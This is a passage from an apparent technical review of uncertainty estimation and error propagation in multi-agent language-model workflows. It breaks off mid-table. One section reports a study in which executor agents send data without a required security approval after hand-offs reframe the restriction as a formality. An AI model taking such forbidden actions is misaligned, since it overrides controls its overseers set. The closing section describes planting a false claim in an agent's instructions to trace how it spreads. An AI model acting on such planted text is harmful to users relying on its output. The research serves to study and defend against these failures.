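The score rises because the mathematics and science agents had some uncertainty of their own. If each had reported an uncertainty of 0.05, the summarizer's score would have been 0.19 for the same wrong answer.

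The three scores also can't all be right as probabilities. An uncertainty of 0.05 would mean that the code agent's answer, 189, has a 95% chance of being correct, and the summarizer's 0.469 would mean that 47.25 has a 53% chance. These chances add up to 148%, but only one of the two answers can be correct. The rule accounts for how far the summarizer accepted each message but not for whether the messages contradict one another, even though the contradiction was the clearest sign of trouble in this case.

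### Double counting of shared sources

The mathematics and science agents made the same mistake, so their errors were probably not independent. The problem is clearest when two agents share a source. Suppose the source is wrong 20% of the time, both agents copy it perfectly, and a third agent accepts both copies. The third agent is wrong exactly when the source is, so its error rate is also 20%. The rule treats the copies as independent risks and gives 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%. With five copies, it would give 67%.

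Each further round of discussion compounds the effect. If the two copying agents then read their own and each other's messages and accept everything, the rule gives 36% after one round, 59% after two and 83% after three, while the true figure stays at 20%.

An exact calculation would need the probability of every combination of right and wrong agents. The number of combinations doubles with each agent, from 16 for four agents to 1,024 for ten. Liu and colleagues accept the approximation so that the score is quick to compute, and *Estimation of Propagated Risk* also avoids storing all the combinations. The inflation may do little harm when every run has the same graph and the scores are only used to rank runs, but it would mislead someone who read 0.36 as a 36% chance of error. AUROC and PRR, the two measures Liu and colleagues report, depend only on the ranking, so neither would reveal the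 inflation.

The rule can be inaccurate even when the sources are independent. Suppose three agents are each right 80% of the time, a fourth takes their majority vote, and wrong agents all give the same wrong answer. The vote is wrong only if at least two agents are wrong, which happens 10.4% of the time. A wrong agent's answer wins if at least one of the other two is also wrong, so its true acceptance weight is 0.36. Even with this weight, the rule gives an error rate of 20.1%, nearly twice the true rate, because it treats accepted errors as independent of one another when they always occur at least two at a time.

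### When the score can fall

An agent can have a lower uncertainty score than its source. For example, if the source has an uncertainty of 0.5, the acceptance weight is 0.2 and the agent's local uncertainty is 0.1, the agent's score is 0.19. But the score can never fall below the agent's local uncertainty, because every factor in the product is at most 1. Accepting another message can therefore only raise the score or leave it unchanged, even if the message independently confirms the answer.

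A second example from Liu and colleagues shows the score falling for a bad reason. Of 36 sunbathing penguins, one-third swim away and another third go into a cave, which leaves 12. Four agents handle the problem in sequence:

| Agent | What it does | Local uncertainty | Weight on previous agent | Propagated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Finds 12 (correct) | 0.15 | – | 0.150 |
| Critic | Suggests 16 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.773 |
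| Refiner | Adopts 16 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.787 |
| Solver | Answers 16 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.738 |

The solver repeats the refiner's answer, so they are either both right or both wrong. The solver's score is still lower, because the rule treats a weight of 0.90 as a 10% chance that the solver did not adopt the error, even though its answer shows that it did.

The critic mistakenly challenged a correct plan. The rule has no term for this kind of mistake, because it assumes that rejecting a message avoids that message's errors and adds no risk. The alarm here came almost entirely from the critic's local uncertainty. If that uncertainty had been 0.10, the same as the solver's, the solver's final score would have been 0.37.

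The other independence assumption is that an agent's own errors are unrelated to the errors it accepts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading message could cause both kinds of error at once. An agent's stated confidence in its answer may also already include doubt about its sources, in which case the rule would count that doubt twice.

### Results on final answers

Liu and colleagues tested the rule on workflows of four agents with three topologies, meaning patterns of who sends messages to whom:

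- in the sequential workflow, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in that order;
- in the hierarchical one, mathematics, science and code agents answer separately and a summarizer combines their work;
- in the decentralized one, four agents without set roles read one another's messages.

The tests used three Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 with 12 billion. Besides GSM8K, the tasks came from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, and MBPP-Plus, a set of exercises in writing short Python functions. All four models date from 2025 and are small by current standards.

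For final answers, they report median gains of 7.32% in AUROC and 41.36% in PRR. These are percentages of the baseline, which was the final agent's local uncertainty alone. The absolute values, averaged over the three models in the main results and all topologies and tasks, are easier to interpret:

| Local measure | AUROC, local only | AUROC, propagated | PRR, local only | PRR, propagated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
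| Probability of the text | 0.634 | 0.678 | 0.243 | 0.325 |
| Stated confidence | 0.586 | 0.653 | 0.157 | 0.274 |

Several of the PRR baselines are close to zero, so a small absolute gain can be a large percentage gain. On MBPP-Plus in the decentralized workflow, the PRR of Qwen3-8B's stated confidence rose by more than 700%, from 0.014 to 0.117, but the resulting score is still poor. On MedQA in the same kind of workflow, the PRR of Qwen3-4B's text probabilities rose from 0.416 to 0.563, which is a larger absolute gain but an increase of only 35%. Percentage gains have no clear meaning when the baseline is below zero.

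Propagation raised AUROC in 67 of 72 comparisons across the four models. Two of the five exceptions involved the largest model in the sequential workflow, where the AUROC of text probabilities fell from 0.715 to 0.677 on GSM8K and from 0.690 to 0.655 on MBPP-Plus.

### Results on intermediate agents

In the decentralized workflow, every agent gives a complete answer that an evaluator can check. The average relative gains in the paper's abstract, 6.10% in AUROC and 47.58% in PRR, are for the second and third agents in this workflow.

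Because a critic's comments have no answer key, Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 judge whether the critic and the refiner had made a serious error on 300 MedQA questions in the sequential workflow with Qwen3-8B. Propagation raised the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.752 to 0.787 for the critic and from 0.671 to 0.789 for the refiner. Human reviewers agreed with the judge on 92% of 50 examples. The judge could see both the correct answer and the workflow's final answer, so its labels may have been influenced by whether the final answer was correct, although it was instructed not to rely on that alone.

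### How much the acceptance weights add

To check the self-reported weights, Liu and colleagues measured how often agents in the decentralized workflow repeated the error when a source they read was wrong. The rate rose from 0.050 among agents that reported the lowest acceptance to 0.973 among those that reported the highest.

Agents can therefore report fairly accurately whether they reused a message. But they report this after answering, when the overlap is already visible. The test also doesn't distinguish an agent that copied a mistake from one that would have made the same mistake anyway.

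The weights matter little for predicting errors. In an ablation with Qwen3-8B and stated confidence, Liu and colleagues set every weight to 1, as if each agent accepted everything it read. The table gives AUROC for final answers from this ablation and the main results.

| Setting | Final agent only | All weights set to 1 | Self-reported weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, sequential | 0.600 | 0.785 | 0.791 |
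| MedQA, hierarchical | 0.604 | 0.719 | 0.722 |
| GSM8K, decentralized | 0.486 | 0.519 | 0.563 |
| Average over all nine settings | 0.565 | 0.653 | 0.664 |

Counting upstream uncertainty without weights raised the average score by 8.8 points, and adding the weights raised it by another 1.1. The weights improved the score in all nine settings, but the gain exceeded 2 points only on GSM8K in the decentralized workflow.

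When every weight is 1, the rule for the sequential and hierarchical workflows reduces to one minus the product of the four agents' confidences. This is the product rule, which can rank runs well even where its estimates of success are wrong. A developer could get most of the benefit of PropUQ-MAS in these workflows by multiplying the agents' confidences.

It is also unclear whether the gain comes from tracking inherited errors. All four agents work on the same question, and a hard question is likely to make several of them unsure, so the upstream scores may help only because they are extra measures of its difficulty. Testing this would require a comparison in which upstream agents report their uncertainty but the final agent never sees their answers.

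### MATU: comparing repeated runs

MATU, short for Multi-Agent Tensor Uncertainty, doesn't follow errors from one agent to the next. It runs the whole workflow several times and measures how much the runs differ. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Every Response Counts*, describe the procedure:

1. Run the workflow ten times on the same task, with a fairly high setting for randomness.
2. Turn every message and tool result into a list of 256 numbers with an embedding model, which gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings.
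3. Stack the lists into a tensor, a table with more than two dimensions. Here the dimensions cover the runs and agents, the steps, and the 256 numbers. The tensor is "ragged" because some runs have more steps than others.
4. Approximate the tensor with a small number $R$ of shared patterns, using a technique called PARAFAC2 that can handle the uneven lengths.
5. Measure how far the approximation is from the original, and add up this error for different values of $R$.

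If $\mathcal{X}$ is the tensor and $\hat{\mathcal{X}}_R$ its approximation with $R$ patterns, the score is

$$U = \sum_{R=1}^{R_{\max}} \big\lVert \mathcal{X} - \hat{\mathcal{X}}_R \big\rVert .$$

Runs that follow the same line of thought should fit a few patterns well and get a low score. Chen and colleagues compare the error to a variance, with the approximation as the average and each run's distance from it as the deviation. The comparison is loose because the score reflects variety within a run as well as disagreement between runs. Ten identical runs have no variance between them, but if each contains five messages about quite different things, one pattern can't reproduce them all and the score is above zero.

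In one case, the method did better than a sum of entropies. The task was to find the distance between the two points where a parabola meets a line, and all ten runs got it right. Some were short, some corrected a mistake along the way and some were long-winded. On a normalized scale, SAUP gave an uncertainty of 0.88 because the long runs accumulated entropy, while MATU gave 0.05.

### MATU's results

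Chen and colleagues tested three systems: Camel, in which two agents take turns; AutoGen, in which a central agent assigns the work; and AnyMac, which chooses the next agent as the run proceeds. The agents used GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B, all released in 2024. The tasks came from MATH (competition mathematics), MoreHopQA (questions that need several look-ups) and MMLU. The table gives AUROC averaged over the three models and three tasks.

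| System | Asking the model whether its answer is true | Agreement between final answers | MATU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camel | 0.581 | 0.542 | 0.661 |
| AutoGen | 0.599 | 0.587 | 0.656 |
| AnyMac | 0.596 | 0.589 | 0.627 |

MATU had the highest AUROC in all 27 combinations of system, model and task. With the two open models, it averaged 0.667 and SAUP averaged 0.578 over the same ten runs. Its lead was smallest on AnyMac, where the order of the agents varies most. With GPT-4o, the strongest of the three models, MATU averaged only 0.610.

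Oddly, GPT-4o seems to have got far fewer MMLU questions right with Camel than Qwen2.5-7B, a much weaker model. When a score ranks answers no better than chance, the area under its accuracy–rejection curve is close to the system's plain accuracy. The weakest scores had areas of about 0.32 with GPT-4o and 0.77 with Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-5 graded the answers, and a fault in the grading or in the GPT-4o set-up would affect the results of every method in that comparison.

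MATU gives one score per task, and that score alone can't identify which agent went wrong. Chen and colleagues looked for this information in the patterns. In one mathematics problem, a pattern that matched a misreading of the question was 2.29 times as strong in wrong runs as in right ones. They call this evidence preliminary, and someone had to read the runs to find it. Like other measures of spread, MATU also misses consistent mistakes.

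### A direct comparison

Liu and colleagues compared PropUQ-MAS with MATU and UProp on MedQA, using Qwen3-8B. They left UProp out of the hierarchical test because it works only on a chain. The time columns show seconds per question.

| Method | Sequential AUROC | Time | Hierarchical AUROC | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATU | 0.718 | 41.4 | 0.626 | 56.0 |
| UProp | 0.650 | 11.3 | – | – |
| Text probability, final agent only | 0.754 | 1.1 | 0.658 | 1.5 |
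| Text probability with PropUQ-MAS | 0.842 | 1.3 | 0.711 | 1.7 |
| Stated confidence, final agent only | 0.600 | 4.1 | 0.604 | 5.5 |
| Stated confidence with PropUQ-MAS | 0.791 | 4.3 | 0.722 | 5.7 |

PropUQ-MAS had the highest scores and took about 0.2 seconds more than the local measure it started from. In the sequential workflow, MATU took about 30 times as long as the version based on text probability.

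The probability of the final agent's text also beat both sampling methods, without any propagation. MedQA therefore suits this local measure unusually well for Qwen3-8B, which gave PropUQ-MAS an advantage from the start. Liu and colleagues wrote their own versions of MATU and UProp because no official code was available when they ran the tests. Results from one model on one set of questions are limited evidence for ranking the methods. MATU would still need more computation in other tests, because it has to run the workflow repeatedly.

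### UMAS: one score from one run

UMAS also scores the whole workflow, but it needs only one run. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026, *UMAS*) designed it for agents that answer the same question and revise their answers over several rounds. The second author, Jinhao Duan, also led the work on UProp.

The raw confidence $c_i$ of agent $i$ in a round is the logarithm of the probability of its whole text. It is always negative, and values closer to zero mean more confidence. From the second round on, UMAS mixes this value with the agent's adjusted confidence from the previous round, $d_i$:

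$$d_i^{\text{new}} = (1-w_i)\,d_i + w_i\,c_i^{\text{new}}.$$

The weight $w_i$ depends on how confident the other agents were:

$$w_i = 1 - \operatorname*{average}_{j}\ \sigma\!\left(\frac{d_j - d_i}{d_i}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The average covers the agents whose messages agent $i$ read. The weight is 0.5 if those agents were exactly as confident as agent $i$, and lower if they were less confident. Li and colleagues describe a case in which the weight approaches 1, so that the new answer replaces the old confidence entirely, but their formula can't produce this case because the fraction inside $\sigma$ is never below −1, so the weight never exceeds 0.73.

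The final score is the average of the adjusted values over all agents and rounds, with the sign reversed so that a higher score means more uncertainty.

In UMAS, an agent with doubtful peers keeps more of its earlier confidence, and the peers' doubt affects the final score only through their own values. In PropUQ-MAS, by contrast, an agent that accepts a doubtful message becomes less certain.

### A worked case that succeeds by accident

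Li and colleagues illustrate the update with a question about how often to sell interest-bearing bonds when each transaction has a cost. The correct answer is 10 transactions. Three agents debated it:

| Agent and round | Answer | Raw confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, round 1 | 5 | −144.25 |
| Agent 2, round 1 | 10 (correct) | −262.37 |
| Agent 3, round 1 | 20 | −59.67 |
| Agent 3, round 2 | 10 (correct) | −182.83 |

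Agent 3 was much more confident than its peers in the first round, so the weight for its second answer is only 0.11. Its raw confidence is −182.83, and its adjusted confidence is −73.69. Li and colleagues say the method reduced the influence of two uncertain peers.

But the confidence that UMAS keeps belongs to agent 3's first answer, which was wrong. The agent then switched to the correct answer, which its least confident peer had given, and the score for that answer improved only because agent 3 had been confident in a different one. If agent 3 had moved from a confident right answer to a hesitant wrong one, the same calculation would have hidden the uncertainty in the wrong answer.

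### UMAS's results

Li and colleagues used two systems. In Debate, three agents exchange answers over three rounds. DyLAN starts with four agents and drops the less useful ones as it runs. Each model answered 200 questions from each of five benchmarks in mathematics, medicine, programming and general knowledge. The table gives AUROC averaged over both systems and all benchmarks.

| Model | Text probability of final answer | Best existing measure | Plain average over the run | UMAS |
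|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.627 | 0.630 | 0.703 | 0.749 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.615 | 0.649 | 0.715 | 0.740 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.680 | 0.689 | 0.731 | 0.758 |

The fourth column is an ablation that averages the raw confidence of every message without adjusting for who influenced whom. For Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4o mini together, this average raised the AUROC of text probability by 8.8 points, and the adjustment for peers added another 3.6. Averaging over the run also improved every other measure that Li and colleagues tried. For perplexity, which corrects the probability of a text for its length, AUROC rose from 0.560 to 0.677.

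This pattern resembles the PropUQ-MAS ablation, and its cause is similarly uncertain. In a debate, each agent gives several answers to one question. Averaging confidence across those answers is close to asking the question repeatedly, so it could reduce noise in the estimate even if no agent adopted another's mistake. The early rounds do add some information, since UMAS's AUROC fell from 0.745 to 0.727 when Li and colleagues scored only the last round.

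Run length could also explain UMAS's lead, because UMAS doesn't correct for it. When Li and colleagues compared only runs of similar length, UMAS's AUROC fell to 0.693, and its lead over the strongest existing measure fell from about 12 points to 8. When they rebuilt UMAS with average probabilities per token, its AUROC was 0.700. Length therefore accounts for only part of the lead.

They also ran the system five times per question, which takes five times the computation, and kept the answer from the run with the lowest uncertainty under UMAS. With GPT-4o mini in Debate, this raised accuracy on AQUA-RAT, a set of algebra problems, from 83.7% for a single run to 96.3%. The best existing measure reached 93.7% with the same procedure, so only 2.6 points of the 12.6-point gain come from using UMAS instead of that measure.

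Li and colleagues note that UMAS needs token probabilities and can't detect a mistake that all the agents make confidently. It also doesn't suit workflows where agents have different roles, such as the planner and critic in the penguin problem. A critic that is certain the plan is wrong writes a confident text, and UMAS would count that confidence as support for whatever the next agent writes.

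## Experiments on whether doubt survives a hand-off

PropUQ-MAS and UMAS collect a confidence score from every agent and combine the scores in separate software. The agents usually receive only one another's text. If the search agent in the revenue example is uncertain whether the figure is €480 million or €400 million but sends only "€480 million", the analyst doesn't receive the other figure or any sign of the uncertainty. Experiments suggest that hand-offs often lose uncertainty in this way. Passing along a confidence score helps if the score is calibrated and relevant to the question the next agent has to answer.

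### The limit on what a downstream agent can know

The appendix to *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* gives an example with three possible search queries. One agent assigns them probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2%, and another assigns 36%, 34% and 30%. The entropies are 0.33 and 1.58 bits, yet both agents send the first query. An estimator that receives only the query has to give both agents the same score.

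The general rule is the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. Let $S$ be the state of the upstream agent, including the alternatives it weighed, $M$ the message it sends, and $Y$ anything that a downstream agent or a program works out from the message. If $S$ can affect $Y$ only through $M$, then

$$I(S;Y) \le I(S;M).$$

No processing of a message can add information about its source.

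Suppose the revenue workflow handles requests about many companies. For half of them, the annual report labels its figures clearly, and the search agent is right 90% of the time. For the other half, two lines in the report could fit the request, and the agent is right 60% of the time. In both cases the agent sends a single figure, with no clue to which case it came from, so the analyst cannot recover the agent's doubt from the message.

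The search agent is right 75% of the time overall, so an analyst with perfect arithmetic can at best state 75% confidence in every answer. That score is calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5. If the search agent added the word "clear" or "unclear" to each figure, the AUROC would rise to 0.70.

The same limit applies to a monitor that observes only the analyst. It can sample the analyst a hundred times, read its token probabilities or inspect its internal calculations, but all of these depend on the search agent only through the message, so the monitor's AUROC stays at 0.5.

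The inequality stops applying once an agent has a second route to the source. An analyst that opens the annual report can find the competing lines itself. Messages also often qualify a figure with a phrase such as "appears to be", which conveys some doubt. The inequality sets an upper limit but doesn't show how much doubt ordinary messages convey, or how much of it agents use.

### Readings at both ends of a hand-off

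*Lost in Communication*, a paper listed by the International Conference on Machine Learning, directly measures how much a signal of uncertainty weakens between the agent that produces it and the agent that uses it, a problem it calls vanishing uncertainty. In the experiment, a subagent answers a request and an orchestrator, the agent in charge, relays the reply. The researchers applied four standard uncertainty estimators to both agents, using three open-weight models. The tasks involved recalling facts learned in training, estimating magnitudes and using tools.

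The orchestrator's uncertainty correlated only weakly with the subagent's, even when the relayed content was fixed. A monitor that checks only the orchestrator would therefore miss much of the risk that began with the subagent. Only the paper's abstract seems to be available, and it gives no correlation coefficients.

Some of the weakness is expected, because an orchestrator that only copies a reply has little intrinsic uncertainty, however doubtful the reply is.

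Noise in the estimators could also weaken the correlation. If each reading had a correlation of 0.6 with the same underlying doubt, and their errors were unrelated, the two readings would correlate at only 0.36 even if the hand-off lost nothing. Comparing two separate readings of the subagent would show how much of the weakness comes from noise. Without that comparison, the result supports measuring uncertainty where it arises but doesn't establish how much of it the hand-off removes.

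A method such as PropUQ-MAS would still detect the subagent's doubt, but the orchestrator could ask the subagent to look again only if the software sent the orchestrator the score.

### Hedges in repeated summaries

Even when an agent writes its doubt down, later agents may remove it. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed a 195-word news article about library renovations through 100 successive calls to Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each call received only the previous message and an instruction to share the important parts with the next agent. They repeated the chain 100 times and tracked 26 details, such as names, dates, percentages, quotations and hedges.

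On average, 8.8 of the 26 details survived. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 calls, after which the messages barely changed. Names and other elements of the basic story tended to last, while supporting evidence and qualifications disappeared quickly. Asking the model at the end to write for a human reader did not restore the lost details, which is consistent with the data-processing inequality.

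In a second study, texts that began with different degrees of certainty all drifted towards moderate confidence. Relaying can thus make firm claims sound weaker and tentative claims sound stronger, so that readers can no longer tell them apart. People who read the relayed texts rated them as more credible than the originals but remembered fewer facts correctly.

A chain of 100 relays is much longer than most workflows, and the instruction encouraged the model to leave things out. The first study also tracked only two hedges, one of which was the phrase "likely to increase". The study is better evidence that summaries drop qualifications than it is of how many would be lost in a single hand-off.

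### When a restriction becomes a caveat

Hand-offs can also weaken an instruction to stop. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to send out a summary about a vendor before a deadline, but sharing it outside the company requires a security approval that nobody has given. A reviewer agent notices that the approval is missing. The hand-off still mentions the approval, but describes it as a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The next agent, the executor, acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

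Sun and colleagues tested 1,296 cases of this kind with six model configurations. The reviewer had identified the restriction correctly in every case. A model then wrote a hand-off under one of 14 conditions. Four conditions passed the restriction on directly, and ten changed how it was presented. The executor saw the hand-off but not the full policy. The table gives the controls and eight of the ten rewordings.

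| Hand-off | Cases | Restriction weakened or lost | Executor chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the restriction directly | 336 | 0% | 0% |
| Puts a deadline first | 120 | 34% | 28% |
| Presents an apparent consensus | 120 | 35% | 25% |
| Cites an earlier approval or exception | 120 | 38% | 24% |
| Leaves the approval for someone later | 120 | 77% | 61% |
| Fits the restriction into an existing plan | 72 | 65% | 29% |
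| Repeats that the risk is low | 72 | 76% | 33% |
| Summarizes through several stages | 72 | 97% | 32% |
| Summarizes but keeps a fixed structure | 72 | 28% | 0% |

Across all 960 reworded cases, the restriction was weaker or missing in 51%, and the executor chose a forbidden action in 28%. Summarizing through several stages damaged more hand-offs than leaving the approval for later, but it led to about half as many forbidden actions, so the amount of damage to the text doesn't determine the action.

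Sun and colleagues set up each condition to create a particular kind of hand-off, so these rates measure how harmful each rewording is, not how often agents would produce it unprompted. They also instructed the executor to treat the hand-off as authoritative and not to treat caveats as a reason to stop. Across all conditions, GPT-5.4-mini never chose a forbidden action, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 58% of cases when it reasoned before answering.

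The scoring of the hand-offs is better supported. Five other models judged 240 of them without knowing the condition or the executor's choice. By majority vote, they found that the restriction no longer worked in 1.6% of the hand-offs meant to preserve it and 90% of the others.

### How this differs from losing a probability

A probability describes how likely something is, but it does not restrict what the next agent may do. In the vendor example, nobody doubted that the approval was missing. The reviewer could have reported this with 100% confidence, and the executor could still have sent the summary. An uncertainty score could also miss the failure, because an executor that treats the approval as a formality may send the summary every time and so appear certain.

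Someone who receives a figure without a confidence score can estimate its reliability from the sender's usual error rate. A usual rate can't replace a restriction in this way, because knowing that 90% of requests have the necessary approval doesn't permit an agent to proceed with one that lacks it.

Sun and colleagues took damaged hand-offs and added back one element at a time. With no repair, the executor chose a forbidden action in 81% of cases. Restating which approval was missing reduced this only to 73%, but adding a label that marked the restriction as a reason to stop reduced it to zero. The damaged hand-offs had often kept the missing approval in some form, but without indicating that the executor should stop because of it.

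Telling executors to check for authorization had a similar effect on their behavior without any change to the hand-off. When executors received the same 64 damaged hand-offs with this instruction, forbidden actions fell from 85% to 1.6%. The test also showed executors a safe fallback action, so the instruction may not account for the whole drop. The hand-offs remained damaged, so a later agent without the instruction could still take a forbidden action.

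These results may overstate how well both repairs would work in practice, because every task contained a valid restriction that nobody had lifted. An executor that refused every request would have scored perfectly. Sun and colleagues suggest pairing such tasks with others where new authorization justifies going ahead, which would show whether a repair preserves restrictions or only makes agents reluctant to act.

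### The case for a carrier other than text

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* argues that a hand-off needs a carrier, something that travels with the output and preserves the doubt behind it. Confidence laundering is what happens without one. A fragile decision becomes a well-formed query or a fluent answer, and that form makes the decision look more reliable than it was.

According to the paper, a confidence score can carry uncertainty from one model to the next, but does so poorly. A score of 60% doesn't show whether the search results were thin, the request was ambiguous or two sources disagreed, and each problem calls for a different response. Explanations in words can give the reason, but they depend on phrasing and may be badly calibrated. The paper therefore proposes passing on information from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally as it processes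 text. A system could convert them into a risk score, add a few vectors to the next model's input, or hand over part of the internal state.

Its experiment used Qwen-1.5B, a very small model, on HotpotQA questions with a web-search tool. The researchers sampled 20 answers to each question and labelled the question uncertain if their semantic entropy was high. A separate predictor then tried to recover this label from what the hand-off contained:

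| Contents of the hand-off | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and a numerical score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a description of the uncertainty | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and hidden-state information | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The hidden states clearly contained useful information. But the experiment can't show that a single number is too little to convey the upstream agent's doubt, because each label was derived from a single number, the agent's semantic entropy. If the agent had sent that number as text, the predictor could have recovered every label. Computing it would have required 20 samples per question, whereas reading the hidden states takes far less computation. The advantage in the table therefore comes from how the system estimates doubt, and it could send the resulting estimate in an ordinary message.

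The accuracy figures also need to be compared with a baseline. Under the strict definition that the paper uses to compare easy and hard questions, 79% of questions counted as uncertain. If the predictor's labels followed the same definition, always guessing "uncertain" would have been as accurate as the written description and more accurate than the numerical score.

No downstream agent acted on any of these signals in the comparison. The predictor had to identify how variable the upstream answers were, not whether they were wrong or whether to search again. The paper does report that giving downstream models an uncertainty signal reduced overconfidence in every model tested. This supports passing on an uncertainty signal but doesn't show that hidden states work better than text.

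Passing hidden states between agents has practical drawbacks, which the paper acknowledges. It requires access to a model's internals, which providers of commercial models generally withhold, and the receiving model has to be compatible with the sender. A person reviewing the run also can't read hidden states. The argument for using them is strongest when both agents run on the same open model and the reason for the doubt is hard to put into words.

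### Passing stated probabilities

The simpler remedy is for agents to write down their probabilities. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) compares this with passing on only a preferred action. Its theoretical example has two agents, Alice and Bob, who each hold part of the evidence for a yes-or-no decision and take turns sending messages.

After Alice's first message favors yes, Bob's evidence puts the probability of yes at either 85% or 55%. If he passes on only "yes", Alice can't tell which, even though her remaining evidence could lower the 55% to 45% and reverse the decision. In a quarter of cases in this example, passing only actions leads to a different decision from the one their combined evidence supports. Passing exact probabilities lets the two agents combine everything they know.

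This requires probabilities that the other agent can trust. Shi and colleagues model a distorted report as

$$\hat p_k = \tfrac12 + c\,\big(p_k - \tfrac12\big) + \lambda\,\big(p_{k-1} - \tfrac12\big),$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the evidence supports and $p_{k-1}$ is the previous agent's message. A value of $c$ above 1 represents overconfidence, and a positive $\lambda$ represents a pull towards what the previous agent said. Suppose Alice reported 70% and Bob's evidence supports 55%. With $c = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, he reports 65%.

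A correction learned from past cases with known answers can undo this. If it uses both Bob's 65% and Alice's 70%, it can recover the 55%. The correction works only if different beliefs lead to different reports. If Bob reported 80% whatever he believed, no correction based on his report could work, because of the data-processing inequality.

Shi and colleagues then tested language-model agents that saw different parts of a maze and had to agree on a move. Passing the probabilities that the models stated was often no better than passing an action alone, but passing corrected probabilities improved decisions in all the models tested. This is the most direct evidence on the remedy, and it supports passing probabilities only after someone has checked them against outcomes. To check them, a developer needs recorded cases with known answers, which are easier to collect for mazes than for open-ended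 research.

### When the next agent needs facts

A perfectly calibrated probability can still be useless to the next agent. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives the example of a customer's order for an electrical connector. One agent knows which of two types the customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent can correctly report only a 50% chance that the delivery matches the order. Exchanging those reports leaves both agents at 50%, but if they exchange the types instead, they can tell whether the right connector arrived.

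For a question with answer $Y$, let $U$ be all the agents' private evidence and $P$ the exact probability that each agent would report. Leaving out evidence that every agent can see, the information lost by sending probabilities instead of facts is

$$\Delta = H(Y \mid P) - H(Y \mid U).$$

In the connector example, this is 1 bit, the whole of the uncertainty.

The loss is zero when the agents have independent evidence about the same question. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be faulty or sound, and three agents each read a different sensor that is right 70% of the time. Two sensors indicate a fault and one does not. Each reading multiplies the odds of a fault by 7/3 or 3/7, so the combined odds are 7 to 3, or 70%. The agents' probabilities of 70%, 70% and 30% are enough to calculate this, although averaging them would give 57%.

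Chu and Shen tested both situations with Qwen3.5 models of 9 and 27 billion parameters and a small Gemma 4 model. Combining probabilities gave the exact answer for the sensors with both Qwen models. On 60 tasks that required comparing orders with product specifications, combining probabilities gave the right answer in 44, while passing on the specifications gave the right answer in all 60. The Qwen models had reported their own probabilities exactly, so better calibration would not have helped.

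The same problem can arise in the revenue example. If one agent supplies revenue and another the number of employees, dividing them is meaningful only if both figures cover the same part of the company. A note that one figure covers the whole company and the other only the software division would reveal a mismatch, but each agent's confidence in its own figure would not. Xia and colleagues warn of a related loss, in which an uncertainty value survives a hand-off but its link to what it describes does not. For example, "70% confident" is little help if the analyst can't tell whether it refers to the amount, the year or the division.

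Supporting facts also mattered in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), which tested subagents' reports on GAIA2, a benchmark for general assistants. Each report contained the subagent's state (including progress and uncertainty), a request for what should change, and evidence from its tools. Removing any part lowered the success rate, and removing the evidence lowered it most. The test doesn't isolate the value of reporting doubt, because the state covered more than uncertainty. Each result also averaged only two runs.

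An agent can't always send every fact, and it may not know which ones matter. Chu and Shen gave one agent a table of 16 or 64 entries and another the code for the entry it needed. With a limit of 64 tokens, sending as much of the table as would fit gave the right answer in 74 of 100 cases. When the second agent sent its code first, both Qwen models got all 100 right. A compressed format made the whole table fit, so the second agent no longer had to send its code, but with a table of 1,024 entries the larger Qwen model misread 3 of 25. It got all 25 right when it could reason for longer.

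## Experiments that inject errors and follow them downstream

A hand-off between agents can hide doubt about a wrong figure, but the damage depends on what later agents do with the figure. Researchers study this by planting an error and following it downstream. Their results seem to conflict with studies of errors that arise naturally. One planted claim reached every agent in most of the workflows tested. In another study, later agents corrected or weakened more than half of the claims tracked.

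### Comparing a clean run with a run that contains an error

The experimenter runs a workflow twice on the same task, with the same models, instructions and settings. The only deliberate difference is an error inserted at a chosen point in the second run. In the revenue example, the search agent's message would contain €400 million in the first run and €480 million in the second. If the writer reports €200,000 per employee in the first run and €240,000 in the second, the inserted figure probably caused the wrong answer.

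Records of ordinary runs, such as those Liu and colleagues used to check the acceptance weights, give weaker evidence of causation than paired experiments do, because a hard question can make two agents wrong without either influencing the other. A paired experiment controls for difficulty by using the same question in both runs.

Language models also vary from run to run, so one pair of runs is not enough to measure an error's effect. If the workflow gives a wrong answer in 20% of clean runs and 70% of runs with the planted error, the error raises the failure rate by 50 percentage points. This comparison doesn't show how often the search agent would make the error on its own. If it does so in 2% of ordinary runs, the error lowers the workflow's accuracy by about 1 percentage point; at 40%, it lowers accuracy by 20 points.

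The estimate is also reliable only if the planted error resembles real ones. An unusually plausible error, or one placed where agents are likely to trust it, would make the estimate of the damage too high. A clumsy edit that contradicts the surrounding text would make it too low.

### How one false claim spreads

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted an outdated notice that a data source had moved. They put it in the system instructions of the first agent, which are the standing instructions a developer gives a model, and then tracked the share of agents that adopted it. An agent counted as adopting the claim if its output stated the claim or relied on it, but not if it mentioned the claim to reject it. The tests covered six common software frameworks for building multi-agent workflows:

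| Pattern | Frameworks | How the claim spread |
|---|---|---|
| Chain: each agent passes its work to the next | LangChain, MetaGPT | One agent at a time |
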